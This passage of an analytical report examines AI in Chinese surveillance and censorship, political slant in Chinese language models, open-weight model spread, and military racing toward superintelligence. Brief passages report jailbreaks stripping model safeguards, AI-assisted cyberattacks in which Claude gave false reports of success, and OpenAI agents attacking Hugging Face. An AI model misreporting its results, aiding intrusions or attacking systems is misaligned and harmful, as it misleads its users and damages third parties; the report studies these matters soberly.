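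This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the economy was under strain and many people were angry about the lockdowns themselves, which would have been miserable even with perfectly accurate codes. The comparison with Xinjiang also suggests that the calibration dilemma is probably most serious when the false alarms fall on people whose cooperation the ruler needs. The health codes affected people all over China, including the Han majority, while the detentions in Xinjiang fell on a minority with little power to punish the government for its errors. The official who spoke to Human Rights Watch recalled that when the camps there ran out of room, the authorities built more.

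Another danger is that a ruler trusts software that is wrong. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that software trained on figures that officials have falsified learns the falsehoods. Democracies have biased software too, but an autocrat has fewer critics who can expose it, so the errors can compound. This is almost the reverse of the historian Yuval Harari's earlier suggestion that AI could turn the concentration of information in one place, a handicap for twentieth-century dictatorships, into a decisive advantage. Farrell later wrote in Crooked Timber that the arguments in *Spirals of Delusion* were plausibility claims, not tested findings.

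Xinjiang shows how such a spiral could work. An official with a quota arrests a man for drinking and records him as an extremist. The platform treats relatives of detainees as suspicious, so it flags his brother. If the brother is sent to a camp too, the records show two extremists in one family, and the leadership takes this as confirmation that extremism is widespread. Outsiders can't tell how often this happened because they haven't seen the central data, but each step is drawn from the evidence from Aksu and the official's account of quotas.

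This kind of blindness may be partly correctable. In Eddie Yang's experiment with Weibo posts, giving the software more censored data barely helped, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China's censors did not control, made it significantly more accurate. Repressive governments can therefore learn from what people say in freer societies, although people who post abroad may not think like those at home.

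As in the model of the dictator's dilemma, a very repressive ruler can be both badly informed and secure. According to the essay's subtitle, AI makes dictators "more dangerous", and a leadership that sees extremists everywhere may detain more people. This would be a disaster for them but would not necessarily threaten the regime.

### Fear without accurate prediction

Those who doubt that errors weaken a regime can also argue that unpredictable punishment frightens people. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst who studies China's use of data for social control, told the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists that state terror works partly because "you don't know when you're not OK." A former resident told Human Rights Watch that people were scared because they didn't know which apps or files on their phones the authorities considered unlawful. Many others said they avoided talking about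 anything of substance with relatives or neighbours.

Anastasopoulos and Lian expect this kind of fear to collapse once people have seen the system fail. That seems right where the state relies on an exaggerated reputation for seeing everything. But people in Xinjiang were afraid because their neighbours had disappeared, and learning that the platform had flagged those neighbours for silly reasons would hardly have made anyone feel safer.

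The Chinese government credits its measures in Xinjiang with three years free of terrorist attacks. Independent observers struggle to check this because the state controls information about violence there. Even if the claim is true, accurate prediction may have contributed little. The consortium reports that police in some villages had orders to detain nearly 40 percent of the adults. At that rate, police choosing names at random would still catch nearly 40 percent of any real opponents.

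## Chinese language models in censorship, policing and foreign markets

The platform in Xinjiang ran mostly on lists and simple rules. It could flag a man for having WhatsApp on his phone, but the flag didn't show what he had written. Large language models, which learn to read and write from enormous amounts of text, could analyse the messages themselves. They can recognise a complaint about the police that contains no forbidden word, summarise years of one person's records in a page, draft reports and translate languages that an officer doesn't speak. Governments have needed many people for this work, so language models could do more than facial recognition to free a ruler from depending on those people.

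The fullest account of what China does with these models is *The party's AI* by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), an Australian Strategic Policy Institute study funded by the Human Rights Foundation. They combined tests of Chinese models with procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements. They warn that officials and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate what their systems can do, and they did not check every claim in detail. An announcement by a county police force is therefore weak evidence that its system works.

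### Reading posts for what they mean

Chinese internet companies have to police what their users write. The older method matches posts against a list of banned words, which people evade with puns and euphemisms. A leak in 2025 suggested that someone was building a better method, using a language model to flag sensitive content. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* describes 133,000 examples meant for the model, including a complaint about rural poverty and a plea for help from someone who says that corrupt police are shaking down entrepreneurs. A word list would struggle with these because most of their words also appear in harmless posts.

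The leaked dataset covers topics including satire, military matters, labour disputes and Taiwanese politics, according to Apostol (2025), in *Advanced Chinese AI Censorship System Exposed by Dataset Leaked Online*. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) notes that the dataset has 38 categories of posts, some as ordinary as sports, and that its exact origin is unknown. The leak supports the claim that somebody prepared material for an AI censorship system, which is weaker than TechCrunch's conclusion that China has developed one.

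There is better evidence that companies already use AI for censorship. Tencent and Baidu sell moderation software to smaller firms, which need it to comply with the law. Baidu's software checks everything first, and people decide the doubtful cases, such as satire. Their decisions help retrain the software.

Outsiders often can't tell which method a platform has used. In September 2025 a microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and long life. Law (2026), in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*, describes a man who then sent a colleague a joke about immortality on WeChat, China's main messaging app. The message vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, presents this as a sign that AI has made censorship more powerful. But someone else tried the same phrase with the same result, so a simple word list could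 explain it.

Companies still hire human censors. Ryan and colleagues studied about a hundred job advertisements for content reviewers from 2025. The most common salary range was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, or roughly $420 to $840. Employers wanted "political acumen" and expected reviewers to report the software's mistakes so that engineers could correct them. Ryan and colleagues expect companies to need fewer reviewers as the technology improves.

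Law is more hopeful for dissidents. Like Eddie Yang, he thinks that fearful people write too little for the censorship software to learn from. Foreign posts made the software more accurate in Yang's experiment, but Law expects them to help only partly, because people inside China use their own codes. He advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly, so that the censors cannot collect more examples of coded speech.

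He also hopes that the cost of control will strain the government. A Taiwanese estimate put China's spending on domestic security in 2019 at 1,331.7 billion yuan, more than its official military budget. Nobody knows whether AI has reduced this spending, but cheaper censorship could hardly reduce it by much. Even 100,000 reviewers on 6,000 yuan a month would cost only 7.2 billion yuan a year, about half a percent of the total, and companies would pay many of them. AI probably helps the censors mainly by letting them remove posts within seconds, before the posts can bring a crowd onto the street.

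### Police, prosecutors and prisons

Many Chinese police forces announced in 2025 that they were using models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had attracted worldwide attention that January. Ryan and colleagues collected cases of this, and the table sorts some of them by how far each project seems to have progressed.

| Who | What the software is for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai prosecutors | Reviewing evidence and recommending sentences | Reported in use, with DeepSeek added in March 2025 |
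| City of Hangzhou | Processing data from across the city | City announced the use of DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025 |
| Police in Weiyuan County, Gansu | Analysing suspects' movements and vehicles | Police announced it in February 2025 |
| Fujian prisons | Profiling inmates from their records, family background and communications | Prison authority said in March 2025 that it was building this |
| Jiangsu prosecutors | Upgrading their case-handling software | Tender in December 2024 |
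| Minzu University, Beijing | Monitoring opinion in minority languages | Research goal |

By October 2024, 89 judicial bodies, 28 of them courts, were using a language model from iFlyTek, a company that also supplies the police and prisons. Such use can range from recommending a sentence to tidying up a form. Anhui province says iFlyTek's software cuts the time prosecutors spend reviewing cases such as theft and dangerous driving by 50 to 70 percent. That is plausible for routine paperwork, and not necessarily sinister. Brazilian courts have developed or adopted more than 140 AI programs for similar tasks.

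Shanghai's system is more worrying. In 2023, prosecutors there began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents. A prosecutor has to give reasons and complete an approval form to drop a case when the system recommends prosecution, or to choose probation when it recommends prison. Tired prosecutors with heavy caseloads will be tempted to agree with the system even when they would prefer to be more lenient.

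Defendants can do little about this. Two academics with inside access to an older Shanghai system studied data from 2018 to 2021 and found that prosecutors told defendants what the software recommended, but not what data it was trained on or how accurate it was. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024.

Shanghai's software leaves prosecutors in place and makes it harder for them to refuse, whereas the repression argument is that AI will take over officials' work. A ruler might prefer Shanghai's approach because he can tighten control over his current officials without waiting for machines that can replace them.

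Language models could also make it easier to question and monitor people in Xinjiang, but only if they work well in Uyghur. DeepSeek's models and most other commercial ones handle China's minority languages badly, because 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans are a small market. In 2023 the education ministry set up a state-funded laboratory at Minzu University that builds models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. The laboratory says it wants to produce a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" and will also study countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

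The Chinese state's language tools are currently weakest for some of the people it watches most closely, and companies still advertise for reviewers who can read Uyghur and Tibetan. This gap may not protect anyone for long, because in 2025 DeepSeek launched a government service platform in the border city of Khorgos that is supposed to understand Uyghur and Kazakh.

### What Chinese models may say

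The models that help the censors must also avoid forbidden content. Under a national standard issued in 2025, a company must discard any source of training data in which more than 5 percent of the material is "illegal or undesirable". It must then test its model with questions covering 31 categories of risk, and at least 90 percent of the answers in a random test of 1,000 questions must be acceptable.

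The model must decline at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, such as those that invite subversion, and fewer than 5 percent of those it should answer, including neutral ones about history or culture. The second limit prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses every question. A test set that Fudan University and a state standards institute prepared to accompany the rules classifies "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values.

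A company can meet these rules by filtering the training text, having people rate the model's answers during later training, or adding a separate program that blocks questions and answers while the model runs. A model may also become slanted without any company intending it. Amed and Knockel (2025) warn in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM* that models trained on state-censored text are more likely to give answers that agree with the state. This could also happen to an American model trained on text from the Chinese web.

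### Measuring the slant

To find out how the rules affect the models, Ryan and colleagues showed several of them 200 images and asked what each one meant. Most of the images concerned sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, Tibet and Taiwan, and the rest were controls. The researchers asked in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and ran each test three times. Where they could, they also compared the same model on servers run by different companies.

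Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered fewer than 30 percent of the sensitive questions on Alibaba's international service. On an American company's servers, Qwen answered 98 percent of them in English, 80 percent in simplified Chinese and 65 percent in traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. GLM, from the Chinese company Z.AI, answered almost everything on American servers, but on Z.AI's own service it answered no questions about images of party leaders.

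Most of the refusals therefore came from a filter around the model, which a foreign company does not get when it downloads the parameters. The filter was also crude. On Alibaba's service, Qwen answered only 85 percent of the control questions, which were mainly about protests in other countries, such as those by Indian farmers. But Qwen still refused some questions in Chinese on the American servers, so those refusals probably came from the model itself.

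Models can also answer a question but leave things out. The Chinese models tended to describe pictures of the Tiananmen massacre without words such as "crackdown" or even "Beijing". When Baidu's Ernie was shown a picture of a London protest by Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, its English answer mentioned that the Chinese government persecutes the group. Its answer in simplified Chinese warned the user to resist cults.

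Software can easily miss this kind of slant. Ryan and colleagues scored how far two answers differed in meaning, from 0 for nearly identical to 1 for no overlap. They gave Qwen a graph of infant deaths that covered the famine of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of forced industrialisation. The English answer blamed forced collectivisation and unrealistic production quotas, while the Chinese answer emphasised famine and medical shortages. The answers differ on who was responsible, but their score was only 0.08.

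The test may exaggerate the problem a little. The researchers told each model its name and developer, which they say encouraged answers that reflected the Chinese rules. A foreign company's app would probably not give the model this information. Evasive answers can also have causes other than political control. ChatGPT would not identify China's former president Hu Jintao in a photograph, probably because of OpenAI's privacy rules, though Google's Gemini named him.

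The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model agrees with. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones. The American models scored 2 to 3 percent.

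CAISI later tested a model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model scored about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and even lower in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions since the DeepSeek test, so the 26 percent doesn't mean that Kimi is twice as slanted as V3.1.

CAISI has an interest in the result, since its job includes helping American AI stay ahead. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes the commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But the Australian study, which used different questions and methods, also found more slant in Chinese than in English. If that pattern holds, people in Nairobi or Lima who ask these models questions in English or Spanish will get little propaganda, while Chinese speakers in Taipei or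 Singapore will get considerably more.

### How widely the models have spread

Many Chinese companies publish their models' parameters, which makes it hard to know who uses them. NIST reports that downloads of DeepSeek models on model-sharing sites rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025. People also publish altered versions of Chinese models, and by some measures these outnumber the contributions of the major American providers combined, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

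But not every Chinese release does well. Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1 had in its own, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. So gpt-oss had roughly twice as many first-month downloads as R1, or more. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because one copy may serve a million customers while another goes unused.

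Not everyone can run the largest open models on their own machines. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model* reports that K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. The people who can run such models themselves mostly work for companies, universities and governments, including repressive ones.

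### Influence or independence?

Open-weight models arguably spread power. A company that downloads a model can change it and keep running it even if the maker disapproves. Researchers can also examine it. Ryan and colleagues could separate Qwen from Alibaba's filter only because Alibaba had published the model. In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the defenders used open-weight models.

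The other reading is that the models spread Chinese influence. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding is sceptical. He agrees that AI surveillance is a real concern but doubts that Chinese AI will entrench repression around the world. He observes that Americans once expected the internet to make China democratic, and it did not. He cites two scholars of internet governance who think Chinese infrastructure is equally unlikely to make governments repressive if they have not already chosen to be.

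This fits the evidence on facial recognition, where many of the governments that bought Chinese systems during unrest were probably inclined to repress anyway. But people already living under such governments can still be worse off if their police get a capable language model for free.

Open weights also weaken the leverage suppliers gain by renting models to autocracies. Anthropic could switch off its best models in June 2026, but not even Alibaba or the Chinese government can switch off a copy of Qwen on a police ministry's own servers. China may gain more lasting influence by selling complete systems, which need maintenance and updates. Law cites leaked documents showing that China already exports internet censorship equipment with AI built into several layers.

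### Taking the slant out

Foreign companies would worry much less about Chinese political influence through open models if they could remove the slant cheaply. Perplexity, an American AI search company, has tried to do this with DeepSeek R1. It trained the model further to remove the censorship and offered the result to its subscribers. It didn't need DeepSeek's help because it already had the model's parameters.

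Ding mentions this as a sign that American and Chinese AI are too entangled to treat as rival blocs, but he gives no test results to show whether the retraining worked. A company can easily check whether a retrained model still refuses to discuss Tiananmen, but it is harder to notice that an answer about the famine leaves out the government's decisions, particularly if its staff read only the English answers. A proper test would ask the same questions in English and Chinese and have people who know the history read the replies.

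In the Australian results, which suggest what such a test would find, GLM's refusals mostly disappeared when another company ran the model without retraining it. Omissions that come from censored training text are probably harder to remove, because somebody has to notice what is missing before they can train the model to include it. Perplexity's version is therefore good evidence that outsiders can reduce the slant, but much weaker evidence that they can remove all of it.

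Adopters of a Chinese model also have to want to remove its slant. Perplexity's subscribers wanted honest answers about China, but a government that censors its own press might keep the slant or add its own.

### Taking the safeguards out

The same freedom lets users remove a model's safeguards against misuse along with its propaganda. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* makes this point and says a ban on Chinese open models would be futile. The safeguards are often weak to begin with. When CAISI's researchers used a common trick for getting round them, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

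Weak safeguards matter more as the models become more capable. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested how well Kimi K3 could attack computers. One test, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives a model a known software flaw and measures how far it gets in turning the flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2 percent and the leading American models 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control in 20 of 41 cases, while K3 never did.

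That is reassuring for now, but K3 helped with the attacks without objecting. In another test, it broke through an entire simulated company network in one of ten attempts, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Nobody was defending the network, so a real one would be harder to break into.

The gap in time is smaller than these scores suggest. The British institute has put open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the US frontier. A police force that wants to summarise files or read messages can easily wait that long. If the gap stays about the same, faster progress in America will also give the police better models sooner.

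American companies could still compete for foreign users, and Washington's programme to export American AI encourages them to. Customers who switch from DeepSeek to an American model will probably see fewer Communist Party talking points. But many people choose Chinese models because they can run and alter them without anyone's permission. To win those users, an American company would have to publish its model's parameters too, which would also let the police download the model.

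## China's armed forces and the claim that AI decides strategic competition

A police force that watches its own citizens can wait eight months for a better AI model because the citizens aren't building one, but an army that waits may give a rival army time to get ahead. The strategic argument depends on this difference. A lead in AI could turn into power over other countries in three main ways.

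### From a better model to more power

Hacking is the most direct way for AI to give a state a strategic advantage. A model that finds flaws in software could help a state steal secrets or shut down a power grid. The state's hackers already have computers and targets, so they need little new equipment.

AI could also affect strategic competition through weapons and command, since it can steer drones, pick out targets and help officers plan. Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that Chinese projects with a lead could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that a higher test score does not produce a drone, because someone still has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the drones to the battlefield. He would ask whether any claimed lead works outside the laboratory, defeats the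 other side's countermeasures and survives the next model release.

The most speculative route, and potentially the most important, is faster research. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does first-class AI research at 100 times human speed, which on paper equals a million researchers. Research has other bottlenecks, but even a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of AI progress into one. The country that owned this AI could then use it for research on missiles, materials and chips.

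### What would count as decisive

People who expect AI to decide strategic competition often speak of a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority so great that one state could impose its will on all the others. Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish two levels. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its enemies in most conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" would not have to fear those either.

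Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that AI will decide strategic competition in June 2024. He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead, use part of it to work on safety and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

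*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds large gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. He seemed to assume that China would not start a war to prevent the American breakthrough, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China at an acceptable cost. He also assumed that Washington would still care about a safety regime once it had won. He feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, but an American monopoly on it could produce a dictator in America.

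Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to any such monopoly. AI might help a state find its enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or build a much better missile defence, but these capabilities would have to be almost perfect. If a country had 300 warheads and its attacker destroyed or intercepted 99 percent of them, three would still arrive. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that the United States would risk losing even one major city in a war with China.

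The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that people can judge this, and compare the attempt to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. Their comparison is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that nuclear forces would fail. A military advantage below the nuclear level is much more plausible, and it could still decide a war over Taiwan.

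### What China's armed forces are doing

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), aim for what is usually translated as "intelligentization", the spread of AI through the whole force, much as earlier armies adopted electricity and computers. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), PLA strategists hope this will let them catch up with the American military and eventually surpass it. However, armies often fail to achieve the goals set out in their doctrine.

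Contracts are better evidence because they show what the PLA pays for. In 2025 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied nearly 3,000 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were still the leading suppliers, but most organisations that won at least two contracts came from outside this traditional defence industry. The PLA can therefore draw on civilian companies, though a contract notice doesn't show whether the product worked or soldiers use it.

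Anthropic also says that the PLA is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. Anthropic has an interest in making this claim because it competes with DeepSeek and wants tighter controls on the chips that Chinese companies can get. The claim is still plausible, since DeepSeek publishes its models and anyone, including an army, can download them. But Anthropic gives no evidence of how well the swarms perform.

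Jeffrey Ding doubts that China is especially good at turning civilian technology into military power. In ChinAI he previews a study that finds China well behind the United States in how efficiently its armed forces and industry share technology, facilities and staff. This is compatible with the CSET findings, because an army can have many private suppliers and still use their products badly.

Cyber espionage is a more concrete example. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its model, Claude, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic believed that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers, though outsiders have limited means of confirming who was responsible. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making the main decisions. Claude's output also included false reports of success, so the hackers had to check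 its results.

If Anthropic is right about the hackers, they didn't need China to lead in AI, because they could use an American model. A lead held by democracies restrains a rival only if the leading companies can keep that rival from using their products.

### If China had built Mythos first

Claude Mythos Preview can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic released it to selected partners in April 2026. A month later, the company said that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access and could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

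The first part of this is probably true. Ding, who rejects most of Anthropic's paper, grants in ChinAI that the point has "some validity", because Chinese rules on software flaws might require a laboratory to share those its model finds. According to a study he cites, the rules are vague about who must report and which flaws count, and the responsible ministry may not be able to handle all the reports. But the security services may not need the rules, because a Chinese company that refused their demands could not count on an independent court to protect it.

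A reasonable first guess is that the advantage would have lasted about eight months, which is roughly how far DeepSeek trailed the American frontier at the time. America might have caught up sooner, because its companies have far more computing power. But the damage could have outlasted the lead, because hackers who get into a network can set up other ways in and stay after the victim has fixed the original flaw.

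Defenders can use the same model as attackers to find and fix flaws. With access to Mythos, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as they had averaged per month in 2025. They could do this because Anthropic chose to share the model with defenders. If China had built such a model first, a government that wanted to spy would have had reason to keep it secret, and American defenders would have gained almost nothing until an American company built its own.

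Secrecy would also have limited what Chinese defenders gained. Much of the software American companies use also runs in China. If Beijing had told a program's makers about a flaw, Americans would have received the fix too, but keeping quiet would have left Chinese companies exposed to anyone else who found it.

Ding is not convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders, and notes that many of Mozilla's systems turned out to be fairly well protected. Hendrycks and colleagues think that attackers have a strong advantage against critical infrastructure. Both views could be right, because a browser can update itself on millions of machines within days, while a water company may depend on old equipment that it can't easily replace or switch off. Defenders who can fix things quickly will probably benefit from such models, and slower ones may be worse off for years.

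So Anthropic is right that coming second, even by a few months, would have been damaging. The case gives less support to the argument that companies should deploy AI as fast as possible. If Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone on the first day, the hackers who used Claude in 2025 might have got the new model at the same time as the people who had to stop them. The Americans benefited from fast development followed by slow and selective release.

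### Weeks or decades

Anthropic says that once a model gains a new ability, such as coordinating a swarm, the government that controls the model can deploy that ability "in weeks, not years". If so, even a lead of a few months would give that government time to use it before rivals caught up.

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) approaches the question through the history of electricity. It treats electricity and AI as general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and depend on other inventions and new ways of working. Factories gained little from just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the work around it, which took decades.

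Armed forces were slow to adopt new technology too. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and Germany finished equipping its air force with radios fifty years later. The table gives some of the dates that Ding and Dafoe collected.

| Application | Introduced | First used in war | Widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in navies | Britain, 1900 | 1904–05 | Britain, 1914 |
| Radio in air forces | 1916–18 | First World War, with poor results | Germany, 1938 |
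| Electric firing of naval guns | Britain, early 1870s | First World War | Half the British battle fleet, 1914 |
| Electrically powered army guns | United States, 1950s | Vietnam, 1960s | United States, 1960s |

People often slowed the adoption of electrical technology. The American navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, because senior officers at sea didn't want people on land giving them orders. Experts also misjudged how electricity would be used. Many predicted death rays, while Bradley Fiske, an American officer who pioneered electrical equipment, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military use. Electricity's main effects came through communications and the electric factories that mass-produced weapons.

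Ding and Dafoe also argue that an army needs a strong civilian industry. Before the First World War, the Russian army sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and bought more electrical equipment than anyone else in the country. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and too few engineers. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, German commanders could listen to Russian marching orders, and the Germans captured 100,000 Russian soldiers. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines, which required a narrower set of skills, so general backwardness does not fully explain its failure with electricity.

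If AI follows the same timetable, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe present this as a rough guide based on a single case, and they mention evidence that new technologies now spread faster. By their dates, the American army's electric guns went from development to mass purchase in roughly a decade, because by then the country had the factories and engineers. An army that already has computers, drones and trained operators could adopt a new AI model much sooner than the first navies adopted radio.

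But "weeks" is hard to defend as a general rule. According to ChinAI, Anthropic's source is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing equipment has shrunk to weeks. Ding adds that people have exaggerated how far AI has entered the drones there. Even if he is wrong, Ukraine has had years of war to build factories and train drone crews. A peacetime army can install new software in a few weeks, but it needs far longer to buy the drones and teach its officers to rely on them. The claim is most believable for hacking, which depends mostly on software.

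The strongest objection to comparing AI with electricity is that AI could help to build its own successors, which electricity could not do. AI already helps to write software and could also help to design factories and train operators, so much of the slow work that electricity required might go faster with AI. Anthropic expects this to strengthen whichever country leads, because models that do AI research will turn an advantage in computing power into better methods.

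Ding draws on an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's bad code, and they had to reorganise their jobs around supervising it. Ding asks how long a whole army would need to make such changes. The question is a good one, but the experience of three engineers is weak evidence that an army would need decades, particularly as newer models may produce less bad code.

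Automated research would probably shorten the delay between an invention and its military use, but not eliminate it. Warships would still have to be built in shipyards, however good their designs, and officers who fear losing authority can obstruct AI as stubbornly as their predecessors obstructed the radio. A leading country whose models improved much faster than its rival's might still gain a lasting advantage. If both countries' models improve at similar rates, the country with more factories and ordinary engineers may gain more, even if its models are a few months behind.

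### Why a bid for dominance invites attack

If the fast view is right, the first country to build superintelligence could soon disarm all the others, so the others would have a strong reason to stop it in time. Katzke and Futerman use the assumption behind the case for racing to argue against it. If China can steal the American research, the lead disappears, and if it can't, it may decide to attack the data centres while it still can.

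They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. China might fail to notice how important superintelligence is, but then it wouldn't be racing and America would have no need to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but that would be difficult for a project that needs enormous data centres and a lot of electricity. Or China might believe that it could win, but only if the race were close, which would leave no time for safety.

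Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers. A state that saw a rival approaching dominance could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, if all else failed, bomb data centres. Since every state would know that its rivals could do this, none would try for a monopoly. Burying the data centres would not help much, because it could make construction three to five times slower and the project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

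*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments keep such a standoff stable by telling each other which actions would provoke which response, building large data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. The paper considers this standoff the default and claims that the United States and China are already in it. That goes too far, because a threat deters only those who believe it, and neither government has openly said that it would bomb the other's data centres.

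It would also be hard to agree on when to strike. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) discussed red lines that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments, and one pointed out that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger it is supposed to capture. A government could measure a score on a test, for instance, but "autonomous self-improvement" is much harder to define. If AI takes over AI research gradually, an attack may never seem clearly justified.

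Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry that if companies learned to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, missile strikes would be the only threat left. Relying on that threat to keep the peace between two nuclear powers would be dangerous.

Defenders of racing can answer that the attack would probably never come. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Politicians may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. History gives some reason to think theft is more likely than war. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but let it go ahead, and the Soviet Union responded to the Manhattan Project by stealing its secrets.

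China could also respond by moving against Taiwan rather than an American data centre. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status could already lead to war. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, a research group, that Chinese leaders might move against the island if they thought American companies were close to a breakthrough. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression, but Bauschard thinks China could see it as "a closing window". Both could be right, since China might be tempted to act before the American lead is settled but deterred afterwards.

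Katzke and Futerman believe that both countries would prefer to hold back if each could trust the other. In their example, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is the better choice when

10p > 2p + (1 − p).

This is true whenever p is more than 1/9, so a state would need very little trust to hold back. But the result depends on giving only 2 points to a state that races alone. If its leaders value that outcome at 9.5, they should hold back only when p is more than 2/3. If they value it at 10 or more, no amount of trust will be enough. Aschenbrenner's supporters would put the value much higher than 2, so the two sides disagree about this payoff, and the model can't be used to determine who is right.

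These warnings apply most clearly to a government that openly seeks a monopoly. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can try to stay generally ahead in technology without racing to superintelligence, and they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That expectation is doubtful if private companies do the work, because a company may use the same data centres to serve ordinary customers and to train its most powerful models. To the Chinese government, a commercial race between American companies could look much like a national bid for dominance, even if the US government had not planned one.

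## The American programme of rapid private deployment

In July 2025 the US government made winning this commercial race its official policy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* states that America is in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that the government should create the conditions for private companies to innovate. Marc Andreessen had argued for much the same thing in "Why AI Will Save the World", which his venture capital firm, a16z, published in June 2023. This section starts with his essay because it explains why he thinks private competition would spread power as well as beat China.

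### Andreessen's case for building faster

Andreessen spends most of the essay arguing that AI is safer than people fear. He thinks it won't kill us, ruin society, destroy jobs or increase inequality. He does expect criminals and hostile governments to misuse it, but he points out that nearly everything they might do is already a crime, and that defenders can use AI as well.

He fears Chinese dominance most. He believes the Chinese Communist Party wants to use AI to control its population, and he expects it to spread this use of AI wherever it builds 5G networks, lends money under the Belt and Road programme or offers apps such as TikTok.

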